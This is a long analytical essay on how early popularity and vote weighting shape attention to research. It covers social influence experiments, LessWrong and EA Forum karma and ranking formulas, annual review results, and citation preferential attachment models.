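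The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a vote couldn't move a comment up the page. A LessWrong user noted this in *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system* and inferred that the bias would be worse on forums that do sort, such as LessWrong. An experiment on Reddit, which uses votes to rank posts, gives this idea mixed support. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, voted at random on new posts. An upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and made a score of 2,000 or more about 25% more likely. A downvote lowered the final score by 5%, and other users' votes did not offset the drop. This fits the idea that sorting worsens the bias, because a post that drops out of sight has few readers who could upvote it. But the upvote effect was less than half as large as on the site without sorting. The two experiments differ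 in too many other ways, such as using posts instead of comments, to isolate the effect of sorting.

### Money, awards and signatures

In a study published in 2014, van de Rijt and three colleagues gave out arbitrary advantages on four websites to test whether luck also leads to success when people have to give money or effort rather than just vote. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) quotes their main figures.

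Researchers chose 200 new projects without any backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and donated to a random half of them. Of the projects that received this donation, 70% attracted another donor, compared with 39% of the others, and the average number of later donations was 2.49 compared with 1.11. On Epinions, a product review site, the researchers rated some helpful reviews as "very helpful" and left equally helpful ones unrated. Two weeks later, the reviews they had rated had received more positive ratings from other users (14.9 compared with 11.4). They also gave an award to some of Wikipedia's most productive editors, who then received more awards from fellow editors than those who had not been given one.

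In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions on Change.org. Those 100 petitions then gained an average of 2.32 more signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, incorrectly reported that the lucky group did significantly better in all four experiments.

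In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) therefore tried again with 400 nearly identical petitions about economic inequality, to which they gave between 5 and 59 signatures. These numbers were too low to get a petition onto the site's popular list, so any effect had to come from people seeing the count. Once the researchers excluded people who had signed more than one of the petitions, the effect was statistically clear but tiny, with about 150 initial signatures needed to gain one more.

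Larger gifts did not help much more than small ones on Kickstarter either. In a second round, 32% of projects attracted funding without a gift, 74% after one donation and 87% after four, but the difference between one donation and four was not statistically significant. More importantly, the gifts made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal (van de Rijt, 2019). People seem to take a first donation as a sign that a project is worth a look, which matters most when nobody has looked yet.

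Watts warned in Yong's article that these websites are simple compared with the systems people care about most, such as careers. Nobody can ethically assign early career success at random. The figures for research funding are only observational. The news outlet Science|Business describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in Canada and Europe, in which 26% of applicants who won early-career funding also won funding later, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The early winners may also have been better researchers, so these percentages alone don't measure how much the first grant helped.

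### Does the better option win in the end?

In all these experiments, popularity influenced choices. Van de Rijt (2019) argues that this is usually not enough to keep a worse option on top. Suppose that people choose between A and B, and that A is worse in the sense that fewer people would pick it on their own. For A to keep its lead, newcomers must choose it at least as often as their predecessors did:

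P(the next person chooses A) ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

Suppose 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first hundred chose it. If each newcomer's chance of choosing A is halfway between that 15% and A's share so far, 55% of the next hundred choose it. That brings A's overall share down to 75%, so the next newcomers choose it only 45% of the time. The share keeps drifting down towards 15%, even though the crowd heavily influences every newcomer.

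Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier sets of experiments and found that social influence was consistently too weak to make errors permanent. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another. When five to eight actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer, people went along with it 37% of the time. When one person had given the right answer, the figure fell to 9%.

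The most direct test of cascade theory used two urns with different mixtures of red and blue balls. Each participant saw one ball, heard earlier guesses, and then guessed which urn the balls came from, earning money for a correct answer. The theory implies that once a few predecessors agree, everyone should ignore their own ball, but many participants didn't. When about 90% of predecessors had chosen the wrong urn, 77% of participants followed them, compared with 57% when 64% of predecessors had chosen wrong. Because people trusted their own evidence more than the theory implies they should, their guesses kept giving the group new information.

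Music Lab also showed signs of correction. Van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking with the songs' quality. With the random-order menu, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78. It was 0.79 in comparable samples of people who had seen no counts, so the distortion had almost disappeared. With the ranked list, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the comparison sample's 0.75, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds. Van de Rijt considers the correction "close to completion" in both experiments, but this seems overstated for the ranked list, which is the more realistic of the two.

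This is more compatible with the original finding than it may appear. U measures differences in the size of a song's success, while van de Rijt's correlations concern the order of the songs. Social influence can turn a slightly better song into a huge hit in one world and a modest one in another without putting a worse song ahead of it. Similarly, two research agendas of nearly equal merit could end up with very unequal funding even if the better one ranked first.

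None of the earlier experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a new one. He paid 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to make seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two environmental proposals. Among participants who saw no information about others' choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. He then showed other participants false counts in which that option led by about 93% to 7%. The first hundred people chose it about half the time, and the next hundred slightly less often. After that, most people chose the other option on every question, and it ended with the overall majority on all seven.

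The better option took a while to overcome the false lead of roughly 110 choices. If 60% of newcomers choose the better option and 40% the worse one, the better option gains 20 choices per hundred people, so it needs about 550 people to catch up. About 3,450 people answered each question after seeing the false counts, far more than took part in a single Music Lab world.

Correction also requires that people can easily consider the unpopular option. In another version, van de Rijt showed participants only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the participant had no choice and the computer recorded that option. The worse option now stayed ahead in two of the seven cases: the environmental proposals and a choice between film stars running for president. Van de Rijt concludes that when bad options persist, it is usually because people never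 get to try the alternatives. He gives the example of science, where textbooks, invited lectures and citation counts make famous scholars' work much easier to find.

But lack of access isn't the only possible reason. In the party-labelled political statements that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, the less appealing answer nearly always kept a majority in some group, even though everyone could choose either one. It is harder to disagree with one's own party than to prefer a different wallpaper. An agenda that people associate with a particular laboratory or camp might be more like the political statements.

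### From songs to research agendas

Researchers should be harder to mislead than these participants because they know their subject, have a professional interest in finding out what works, and can argue with each other. Asch's experiments with a single dissenter suggest that even one public objection can lead many people to trust their own judgement, at least when the error is easy to see once someone has pointed it out.

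Discussion could also make influence stronger. Music Lab's visitors could not share opinions, and Salganik and colleagues suspected that this and the short list of songs made social influence weaker than in real cultural markets. People in a research community hear about popular work from friends, supervisors and funders, whose views matter more than an anonymous number. In the news-site experiment, herding also depended on whether the opinions came from friends or enemies.

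The largest difference between Music Lab and alignment research is how long it takes to judge quality. A visitor to Music Lab could try an unpopular song in a few minutes, and a download immediately gave the next visitor some information. A researcher may need months to try an unpopular agenda, and a fair test of whether it helps make AI systems safe may take years. Until then, newcomers can see that others have joined but can see few results, and earlier choices matter most under these conditions. Evidence about a forum post can come much faster, because a specialist may find the flaw in an argument in an hour, but the post may leave the front page before many specialists have seen it.

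The number of choices matters as well. Suppose one research group a week chooses between two agendas, and 60% of them choose the better one. If the worse agenda started ten groups ahead, its lead would last about a year, and a lead of 110 groups would last more than ten years. In that time, the groups working on the more popular agenda would also develop tools, train students and set up courses. This would make the agenda more useful to join even if the original idea was worse, whereas downloading a song did not improve it for the next listener.

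## How do forum votes steer readers, and do they find the best work?

On LessWrong, some users' votes count for more than others'. A reader can click for a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong one. A page on the site by jimrandomh and others lists what each is worth. These are some of the steps:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
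| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A newcomer's strong vote therefore counts a tenth as much as one from a user with 25,000 karma. Differences among established users are smaller, because each further point takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, published in February 2025, most long-term users have a strong vote of 8 or 9 points, and a few have one of 14. The table covers only LessWrong karma, not the second score on posts from the Alignment Forum.

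A user's influence also depends on how often they vote strongly, which the table does not limit. A user with 1,000 karma who always casts strong votes gives 6 points per vote, three times as much as a veteran who casts only normal votes.

### From votes to a place on the page

The front page's "Latest" list ranks posts by a formula of this form:

score = karma / (age + b)^a

The constants a and b determine how quickly posts sink. By default, the site also boosts posts tagged "rationality" or "world modeling" (how the world works). The team introduced these boosts when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. As a result, an alignment post with neither tag needs more votes than a post tagged "rationality" to reach the same position. Users can also set their own boosts and penalties for tags.

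The team took the formula from Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers. Its description of the formula leaves out the values of a and b, so the example below borrows the Hacker News version, which may make posts sink faster or slower than LessWrong's does. According to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula*, an analysis of code that Hacker News released, the ranking is

rank = (score − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

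multiplied by penalties for some posts, such as those with many comments and few votes. Every post starts with a score of 1, which the formula subtracts.

Imagine that post A goes up at noon and post B at one o'clock, and that they are equally good. A user with 25,000 karma happens to be online and gives A a strong upvote, worth 10 points. B gets a strong upvote from a newcomer, worth 1 point. At two o'clock their ranks are

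A: 10^0.8 / 4^1.8 = 0.52

B: 1^0.8 / 3^1.8 = 0.14

B needs 6 points to overtake A's 10, so being an hour younger helps B noticeably at this stage, but not for long. If nobody else votes, A's rank is 3.8 times B's at two o'clock and 5.9 times B's at noon the next day, when an hour's difference in age hardly matters.

Other people vote too, but only on the posts they see. Suppose A's higher place brings it 60 readers an hour while B gets 20, and one in ten readers of each post gives it a point. By five o'clock, A has 28 points and B has 7. Readers liked the posts equally, but A's position alone has increased its lead from 9 points to 21, and the whole lead results from who was online in the first hour.

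Every post eventually falls in the ranking as it ages. With the Hacker News constants, even a post that gets 100 votes an hour will in time fall behind a new one that gets 10. But the karma that an early lead helped a post gather stays visible to anyone who finds the post later.

### A recommender that found clickbait

The Latest list shows almost only recent posts. The LessWrong team thought this was a poor introduction to the site, since the best posts for a newcomer are unlikely to be from the past week or two. In mid-2024, the team announced in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that logged-in users would see the "Enriched" list by default. Half of its posts come from Latest and half from a recommendation engine, which chooses from more than ten years of posts based on each user's history.

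The engine came from an outside company, Recombee. In the first results, a randomly chosen test group clicked on recommended posts at a rate 20–30% higher than the control group. When the team looked at what these people had clicked on, it found that the engine had achieved the gain by showing them the posts most like clickbait, such as one titled "If you weren't such an idiot...". The engine also kept showing the same few posts from the top of its list.

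The team made the recommendations rotate and required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, 30% to be between 30 days and a year old, and 20% to be less than 30 days old. The site lost some of the extra clicks as a result, but the team thought this was obviously worth it to keep the site from drifting towards clickbait.

Votes did little to help the team tell good posts from clickbait. Readers seldom voted, and they voted even less on old posts, perhaps because a vote seemed to matter less there. When they did vote, clickbait got at least as many votes as newer posts. The recommendation engine also recorded whether readers scrolled as far as the comments. None of these signals measured quality well, so the team relied on click rates and on checking whether the recommendations seemed good. It rated the recommendations 7 out of 10 for post quality and 6 out of 10 for how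 well they suited the user.

The quotas widened the range of dates but did not directly widen the range of authors or agendas. An old post that the engine recommends may well have received many clicks when it was new.

Keeping half the list the same for everyone also lets someone who comments on a new post assume that other regular users have at least seen its title, and it lets discussion gather in one place. Personal recommendations weaken these benefits because users see different posts, but that should also make it harder for a few posts to collect everyone's votes.

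The team called the arrangement experimental and kept changing the page. In 2025 it tested an optional scrolling feed that mixes posts with comments, and one user worried that short items would draw attention away from posts of a few thousand words. The front page may therefore use a different mix in late 2026.

### Do weighted votes entrench established views?

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) serves people who want to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. It shares LessWrong's software and, like LessWrong, gives users with more karma stronger votes. Its users have argued for years about whether votes should be weighted this way.

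Critics describe a feedback loop in which people with popular views earn karma, their votes gain weight, and those votes raise other posts with the same views. One user added that this gives people a reason to downvote an opponent's old posts, since losing karma weakens the opponent's future votes. The forum's moderators forbid this and can check an account they suspect of mass downvoting, but they normally can't see who voted on what.

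How strong the loop is depends on how steeply the weights rise. Take a forum with two camps of 67 and 33 people, each of whom upvotes every post from their own side. With equal votes, a post from the larger camp gets about twice as much karma. If the strength of a vote were proportional to the voter's karma, the next posts would differ by a factor of four and the ones after that by a factor of eight. LessWrong's weights rise far more slowly. If members of the smaller camp have 25,000 karma each and members of the larger camp 50,000, their strong votes are worth 10 and 11 points, so the ratio is

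(67 × 11) / (33 × 10) = 2.23

With equal votes it would be 2.03. Normal votes are worth 2 points on both sides, so they wouldn't widen the gap. The larger camp wins mainly because of its size.

Vote weights matter more when few people have voted. If a post gets nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, the votes lower its score by 6 points even though three-quarters of the voters upvoted it. If that happens in the first hour, most potential readers may never see the post.

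Defenders of weighted voting reply that users whose writing others have found useful tend to be good judges, and that the weights limit the damage from trolls and fake accounts. One pointed out that the EA Forum's highest-karma users include a fierce critic of the community's main institutions, so high karma doesn't require agreement with those institutions. An opponent answered that people who dislike the system may have left, which would make it look more popular than it is.

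Outsiders probably have the most to lose. An academic who posts about an unfamiliar agenda may have colleagues who understand it better than anyone on the forum, but each colleague's strong vote would be worth only 1 point.

### Voting towards a total

Some users vote to move a post's score towards the total they think it deserves, which works against runaway scores. One LessWrong user described strongly downvoting a post that they would have upvoted if its karma had been lower.

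If five such voters think a post deserves 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 points, and their votes have equal weight, its karma will settle near the median, 30, because above that more of them vote down than up. A post that reached 60 through early luck would fall back, because four of the five would vote against it. If they voted only on whether they liked the post, all five might upvote it, and it would keep the points it gained by luck.

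Supporters also argue that ordinary voting measures how many people like a post much better than how strongly they like it. A post that everyone considers barely worth an upvote can outscore one that half the readers find extremely important. Strong votes reduce this problem, but only for voters who use them sparingly.

Opponents object that the result depends on the order in which people vote, since the same reader might vote a post up in the morning but down in the evening. A median also hides what a minority values. If 45% of readers love a post and 55% find it ordinary, the score settles at the level of an ordinary post. This could easily happen to specialised research, because most readers can't tell how good it is. Some people who vote towards a total avoid the problem by not voting on posts they have no firm opinion about.

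The correction also depends on voters choosing their target score independently of the score displayed. One user planned to treat a post's current karma as evidence of its value to the community. If a post reaches 60 by luck, such a reader will also set a higher target for it, and much of the correction disappears. On the news site where researchers added random upvotes, users didn't correct them.

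After a LessWrong poll about this voting practice, one opponent conceded that most participants seemed to favour it. People who answer a poll about voting are probably not typical voters, so the result is weak evidence of how many of the site's users vote this way.

### Subjects that everyone can judge

The EA Forum's staff noticed that the ten posts with the most karma in 2022 were all about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of all karma. They suggested that more people feel able to vote on these posts. Most votes are upvotes, so a post's total depends heavily on how many readers have an opinion about its subject, and nearly all forum users have opinions about the forum.

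For example, suppose that 100 people can understand a technical post, and 40 of them upvote it and none downvote it. Another post complains about the site's font, which 1,000 people have a view on, and 100 of them upvote it and 40 downvote it. If each vote is worth one point, the font post scores 60 and the technical post scores 40, even though only 10% of the font post's readers upvoted it, compared with 40% for the technical post.

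The font post then stays on the front page longer and collects more votes. The staff worried that authors would take such scores as a sign of what the community values and write accordingly. They moved community posts to a separate section of the front page. After a trial of about a month, they decided to keep it, as they reported in *Design changes and the Community section*.

One user defended the scores, arguing that general readers can take high karma as a sign that a post is both interesting and accessible to them. On this view, posts with high karma are seldom bad, but good posts that are technical or that few people have seen often score low. Karma may suit someone who is browsing, but it's much less useful to an alignment researcher looking for the best work on a narrow problem.

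The effect of the audience is easiest to see when the same text appears in two places. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* compared the scores of 189 posts published on both LessWrong and the EA Forum through the sites' cross-posting function. For every 100 points on the EA Forum, posts about productivity and rationality received about 161 on LessWrong, while posts about causes other than AI safety received about 35. Among AI safety posts, those classed as "hypothetical" received about 151 points, "practical" ones 97 and "factual" ones 81.

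A speculative post on AI safety scored almost twice as high on LessWrong as a factual one with the same EA Forum score. If this is typical, LessWrong voters favour speculative work more than EA Forum voters do, and a researcher who wanted karma could learn to write for one audience or the other.

These figures are rough because there were only 32 factual posts, one person sorted all the posts into categories, and the method assumed that a post with no karma on one forum would have none on the other. Authors also choose which posts to cross-post. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show which forum's votes better reflected the posts' quality, or whether either forum had given speculative work too much attention.

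### Karma compared with later judgement

LessWrong holds an annual review to reassess posts after the initial excitement has faded and their flaws have had time to surface. The review at the end of 2020, for instance, covered posts from 2019, which were then between one and two years old. In the usual format, users nominate posts for two weeks, and those with at least two preliminary votes advance. Users then spend a month reviewing and debating the posts. Those with at least one review go to a final vote, which lasts two weeks. The vote is quadratic, meaning that each extra vote for a post uses more of a user's limited points than the last, so voters have to save strong support for a few favourites.

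If early votes found the best work, they should agree with the votes in the later review. For posts from 2018, the first year under review, one user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and the final vote. It rose to 0.425 without one post that the user thought voters had marked down because of its author. These correlations mean that a straight-line fit on karma accounts for about 13% of the variation in review votes with that post included and 18% without it.

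The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and unclear above that. One user took this as weak evidence that the most popular posts had gained votes because they were already popular. Another saw a good fit apart from three outliers at the top. A member of the LessWrong team thought the very high scores might have arisen because the site made everyone vote at full strength until June 2018.

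*2019 Review* reports the votes of 88 people on 116 posts and little correlation between review votes and karma in either year. The team welcomed this because a review that only reproduced the karma ranking wouldn't have been worth the effort. Comparing the votes with karma is a reasonable way to test whether the review adds something new, but the difference could come from noise as well as better judgement.

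A low rank could mean that voters rejected a post's argument or that they never considered it. In the 2019 review, for example, the alignment post *Thoughts on Human Models* warned of the risks of building AI systems that contain detailed models of people. It finished far down the list, although one commenter considered it among the five or so most important posts of the past five years on AI safety and machine learning. One of its authors guessed that readers were put off because it named a problem and offered no alternative. Another commenter had read the arguments and found most of them weak. The first commenter regretted not having written a review, which might have started this discussion before the vote.

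Estimates from the EA Forum are similar. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compared karma with one researcher's estimates of how much good prize-winning posts had done, and found a correlation of 0.4. This is very weak evidence, because the sample was only eight posts and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The same page cites a figure of 0.47 for the relation between karma and rankings in the forum's Decade Review, after adjusting for later posts' tendency to get more votes.

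The newest results, *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, appeared in February 2026. Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, of which 671 were nominated and 196 received at least one review and a positive total. The site selected 50 for display as the best of the year. The review had 363 voters and 94 reviewers. The results don't include a correlation with karma.

Such a correlation would also be harder to interpret now. Since the review of 2023 posts, the team has multiplied each person's review votes by the strength of their strong vote, so the users with the most influence over karma also have the most influence over the review results. Karma also affected earlier reviews. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first one, and for several years afterwards, votes from users above that threshold counted three times as much as other people's.

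Still, the review's rankings differ somewhat from what is fashionable at conferences. A paper on AI control, a subject almost absent from Silva and Oduro's conference count, came first among the posts of 2023. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique of a much more crowded agenda, finished 26th, well ahead of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a prominent interpretability result that finished 74th.

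### Why these correlations can't settle the matter

Karma and review votes both depend on how many people read a post. A post that stayed on the front page for three days has more readers than one that left it in an afternoon, so more voters remember it at the review a year later. Suppose 40 voters have read one post and 10 have read another, and every reader gives their post 2 points. The totals are 80 and 20, although both sets of readers were equally impressed. The review then seems to confirm the karma ranking, but both may reflect luck in the first hour after posting.

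The review also can't identify good posts that everybody missed. Only about 4% of posts from 2024 received a review and finished with a positive total. An excellent post that nobody read has low karma and no nomination, so the comparison never counts it as a mistake. Leaving out most low-scoring posts can also make the correlation weaker than it would be across the whole site, because it removes the clearest contrast between good and bad posts.

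A weak correlation doesn't prove herding. Voters may have changed their minds because of new evidence, or valued a post for news that was useful only that week. Plain noise would be enough as well. If karma and review votes each have a correlation of 0.7 with a post's merit, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

That is close to the figures from both forums, without anyone copying anyone.

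A strong correlation would not rule out herding either. If a post became famous by accident and voters still admired it a year later because it was famous, herding would have raised both its original score and its review score, bringing them closer together. Herding lowers the correlation only if its effects wear off before the review.

Random assignment would avoid these problems, but there seems to be no published randomised test of votes on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. *Meta* asked LessWrong's users whether the bias found on the news site mattered there too, and whether LessWrong's culture reduced or worsened it, but didn't test it. The recommender trial randomly assigned people, but it changed which posts they saw and measured their clicks.

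A developer of the EA Forum has written that the software already includes a system for randomised comparisons, which the team under-uses. LessWrong could use such a system to add one upvote to a random half of new posts, then compare the two halves' karma after a month and their nominations a year later. With about 4,800 posts a year, of which 14% are nominated, the test would probably detect a rise to 17% among posts given the extra vote. If the vote raised karma but not nominations, the early advantage would have faded by the time people looked back, whereas a rise in both would mean that chance early votes also affect which posts are later nominated.

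## Why do cited papers attract more citations?

Researchers find many papers in the reference lists of other papers, so they are more likely to come across one that already has many citations. They may also take a high count as a sign that the paper is worth reading, or think that leaving it out would look careless. Citations could therefore bring more citations whatever the paper's merit. This is a case of cumulative advantage, in which early success raises the chance of later success. Sociologists also call it the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Robert Merton used the name in 1968 to describe how, when two scientists independently make the same discovery, the more famous one tends to get the credit.

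Price turned the idea into a simple model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball and, if it is red, puts it back with an extra red one and draws again. A black ball ends the game. The chance of drawing red is one-half on the first draw and, if the game gets that far, two-thirds on the second and three-quarters on the third. Half of all urns produce no red draws, while one in a hundred produces 99 or more, even though all the urns start out identical.

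### From a citation rule to a power law

In the citation model, each new paper cites m earlier papers, choosing each with probability proportional to k + a, where k is its citation count so far and a is a constant. Without the constant, a paper with no citations could never get its first. Price counted publication itself as the first success, which makes a equal to 1. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, solved the model for any positive a.

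Suppose the field has n papers. They have about mn citations between them, so their weights k + a add up to n(m + a). When the next paper appears and cites m others, a paper with k citations can expect to gain

m(k + a) / (n(m + a))

If β stands for m / (m + a), the growth rate is

dk/dn = β(k + a) / n

In other words, when the field grows by 1%, each paper's k + a grows by β%. A paper that appeared when the field had i papers started with no citations, so it now expects

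k = a[(n/i)^β − 1]

Only the paper's age matters. The papers with more than k citations are those that appeared early enough, and rearranging the formula gives their share of the field:

(a / (k + a))^(1 + a/m)

For large k, this share falls in proportion to k^−(1 + a/m). The share of papers with exactly k citations falls one power faster, as k^−(2 + a/m). This distribution is a power law with exponent 2 + a/m and a long tail of papers with very high counts. The derivation assumes each paper gets exactly its expected number of citations, but Newman's exact solution has the same exponent.

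Take a field where m and a are both 20, so β is one half and the exponent is 3. A paper that appeared when the field was a quarter of its present size expects

20 × (√4 − 1) = 20 citations

and one that appeared when the field was a hundredth of its present size expects

20 × (√100 − 1) = 180 citations

The two papers are equally good, but the older one has had more time to be cited and now also gains citations faster. Its weight is 200 and the younger paper's is 40, so it will gain five times as many citations from now on. By the time the field has doubled, the older paper's expected gain is 83 citations and the younger paper's is 17.

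In this example, the earliest 1% of papers receive 19% of all citations, and the most recent half receive less than 9%. The Gini coefficient of the expected citation counts is 0.67, compared with about 0.50 in Music Lab's most unequal condition, which listed the most downloaded songs at the top.

*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) introduced the best-known version of the model. It proposed the same mechanism independently of Price, to explain why a few web pages have so many links, and named it preferential attachment. In this version, each new page links to *m* others, and a page's chance of receiving more links is proportional to all the links it has, including the *m* it made itself. This is Price's rule with *a* equal to *m*, which always gives an exponent of 3. Barabási and Albert also simulated a growing network in which new pages chose their links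 at random, and very popular pages practically disappeared.

The constant a determines how much luck matters among papers of the same age. A paper's first citation doubles its chance of getting the next one if a is 1, but raises that chance by only 5% if a is 20. In Newman's solution, the variance among papers of the same age is their mean plus the square of their mean divided by a. If such papers average 100 citations, the standard deviation is about 100 when a is 1 but only 24 when a is 20. Preferential attachment therefore always gives early papers an advantage, but it makes any one paper's citation count highly unpredictable only if a is small.

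### Do the first papers in a field really win?

Newman tested the model on 2,407 physics papers about the theory of networks, on which physicists had written almost nothing before the late 1990s. By 2008, the earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations, the second tenth 26 and the latest tenth 0.08. The model fitted well with the parameter a at about 6.4. It also fitted 24 years of papers on "strange matter", a topic in particle physics, apart from a bump for papers published around 1999 to 2001, which Newman attributed to real scientific developments.

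Newman found no first-mover effect among papers on adult neural stem cells. These papers belonged to a larger and older literature on neural stem cells, so the first of them competed with many existing papers for citations. The first-mover advantage seems to depend on whether a topic is a field of its own, with few other papers for later authors to cite.

Early papers have more citations partly because they deserve credit for going first. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and finds that whichever paper came out first tended to have more citations. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations.

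Newman also found more highly cited late papers than the model predicts, which means that researchers do notice good work published later. To find them, Newman compared each paper's citation count with the average for papers published at about the same time. The most cited paper in the set, with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 standard deviations above that average. A 2006 paper with only 63 citations was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its own period, though it would rank far lower by raw citation count.

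### Adding quality and age

Real papers differ in quality, and most of them lose their readers eventually. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, made the chance of a new citation proportional to three quantities multiplied together: the citations a paper already has, its "fitness", and a factor that declines as its novelty fades. Over its lifetime, a paper then collects

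m(e^λ − 1)

citations, where λ is its fitness relative to other papers and Wang and colleagues set m to 30. How soon the citations arrive and how fast they tail off make no difference to the total.

The exponential means that feedback magnifies differences in fitness. The last column below shows what papers would collect if existing citations had no influence.

| Relative fitness (λ) | Lifetime citations | Without preferential attachment |
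|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 30 |
| 2 | 192 | 60 |
| 3 | 573 | 90 |

With feedback, a paper that is three times as fit gets eleven times as many citations (573 compared with 52). Citation counts still rank these papers correctly, but they greatly exaggerate the difference in value. Wang and colleagues calculate that preferential attachment makes no noticeable difference for papers that end up with fewer than about 8.5 citations.

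Whether age or fitness matters more depends on how much papers differ in fitness. According to *First to Market is not Everything* (2007), a mathematical analysis of preferential attachment with fitness, first movers keep their advantage when fitness is nearly equal, but fitter newcomers grow faster when it varies more.

But Wang and colleagues define fitness as the research community's response to a paper, not as its merit, because they consider it impossible to measure novelty and importance objectively. A paper whose authors are famous, or which a popular blogger recommends, will have a high fitness for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues report that papers of equal fitness from three journals of very different prestige had similar citation counts after 20 years, even though those in the most prestigious journal were ahead at first. But they estimated each paper's fitness from its citation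 history, so papers of equal fitness were bound to end up with similar totals. The result therefore doesn't show that a journal's prestige is unimportant in the long run.

The model does better at forecasting. Given the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s, it predicted a citation range for 25 years later that was correct for 93.5% of them. It is much less useful for the papers that matter most. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) examined 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968 and argues that such models are very likely to fail to predict, from the first ten years of citations, which papers will be highly cited after 50 years. The papers that became highly cited didn't stand out early on, which is also evidence against the idea that a lucky start decides everything.

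### Why a skewed count can't separate merit from feedback

Citation counts are very unequal in every field, but this doesn't establish preferential attachment, because differences in merit can produce the same pattern. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), a review of such patterns, notes that preferential attachment and the power law have become so closely linked that researchers often treat one as evidence of the other.

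Papers with more citations can gain new ones faster even when no reader is influenced by anyone else. Suppose nobody looks at citation counts, and half the papers in a field are good and get four citations a year, while the other half are ordinary and get one. After five years, the good papers have 20 citations each and the ordinary ones have 5. In the sixth year, the good papers gain four more and the ordinary ones gain one. An analyst who plots new citations against old ones will find that papers with four times as many citations gain four times as many new ones, which is the same pattern that preferential attachment predicts.

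Golosovsky (2018) proved in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* that, under broad conditions, the same growth equation results whether papers attract citations because they are popular or because they are fit. The equation has the form derived above, with a factor for ageing, and the constant *a* mostly reflects how much papers differ in fitness. *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment* describes a network that never grows and in which nobody favours popular members. Each member has a fixed fitness, and links depend only on the fitness of the two members involved, yet a power law can still appear. The paper calls this "good get richer".

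Researchers disagree about the shape of the tail. In *Citation models and research evaluation*, Traag (2022) reviews the literature and concludes that citations to papers from one field and year roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is also heavily skewed but has a thinner tail than a power law. Combining papers from several fields and years can make the tail look more like a power law. According to Traag, the fundamental problem is that nobody can observe research quality. If researchers could, they would only need to check whether the citation gap between equally good papers with different early counts later widened.

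The next best thing is to find cases where a paper's visibility changed for a reason unrelated to its quality.

### One day at the top of a list

Every weekday, arXiv announces new papers by email and on a web page, roughly in the order they arrived. In the early 2000s, the astrophysics list had about 30 papers a day, and readers had to scroll down to see more than the first two. A paper's position lasted one day and did not appear in the archive.

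Haque and Ginsparg (2009) counted the citations that 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 had received by August 2008. Papers that had been first on the daily list had a median citation count 83% higher than papers lower down. This could be because authors competed for the top position mainly with their best work. The first papers to arrive after the 4 p.m. deadline went to the top of the next list, and five times as many papers arrived in the ten minutes after the deadline as in a typical busy ten minutes.

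Haque and Ginsparg therefore looked separately at papers that arrived more than half an hour after the deadline and still came first, for instance because nobody had rushed that day. The people who submitted them apparently hadn't tried for the top spot, but the papers still did better. Haque and Ginsparg repeated the comparison for two areas of theoretical particle physics, one concerned with topics such as string theory (hep-th) and one closer to experiments (hep-ph).

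| Field | Citation advantage of all first-place papers | Citation advantage of accidental first-place papers | Download advantage of accidental first-place papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| hep-th | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| hep-ph | 100% | 71% | 46% |

Astrophysics papers that landed in the top three positions by accident had a median of 12 citations four to six years later, compared with 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40. These numbers are small, but a single day's position was associated with a third more citations. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the additional readers produced a few early citations, which then led to others. They compare this to Music Lab.

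The positions weren't truly random. A paper submitted late could be listed first only on a day when few authors had rushed to submit, and if such days also had shorter lists, every paper on them would have had less competition. But another result also points to visibility. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that in two particle physics communities, papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, almost as many as those near the top. It is hard to see why better papers would gather at both ends of the list.

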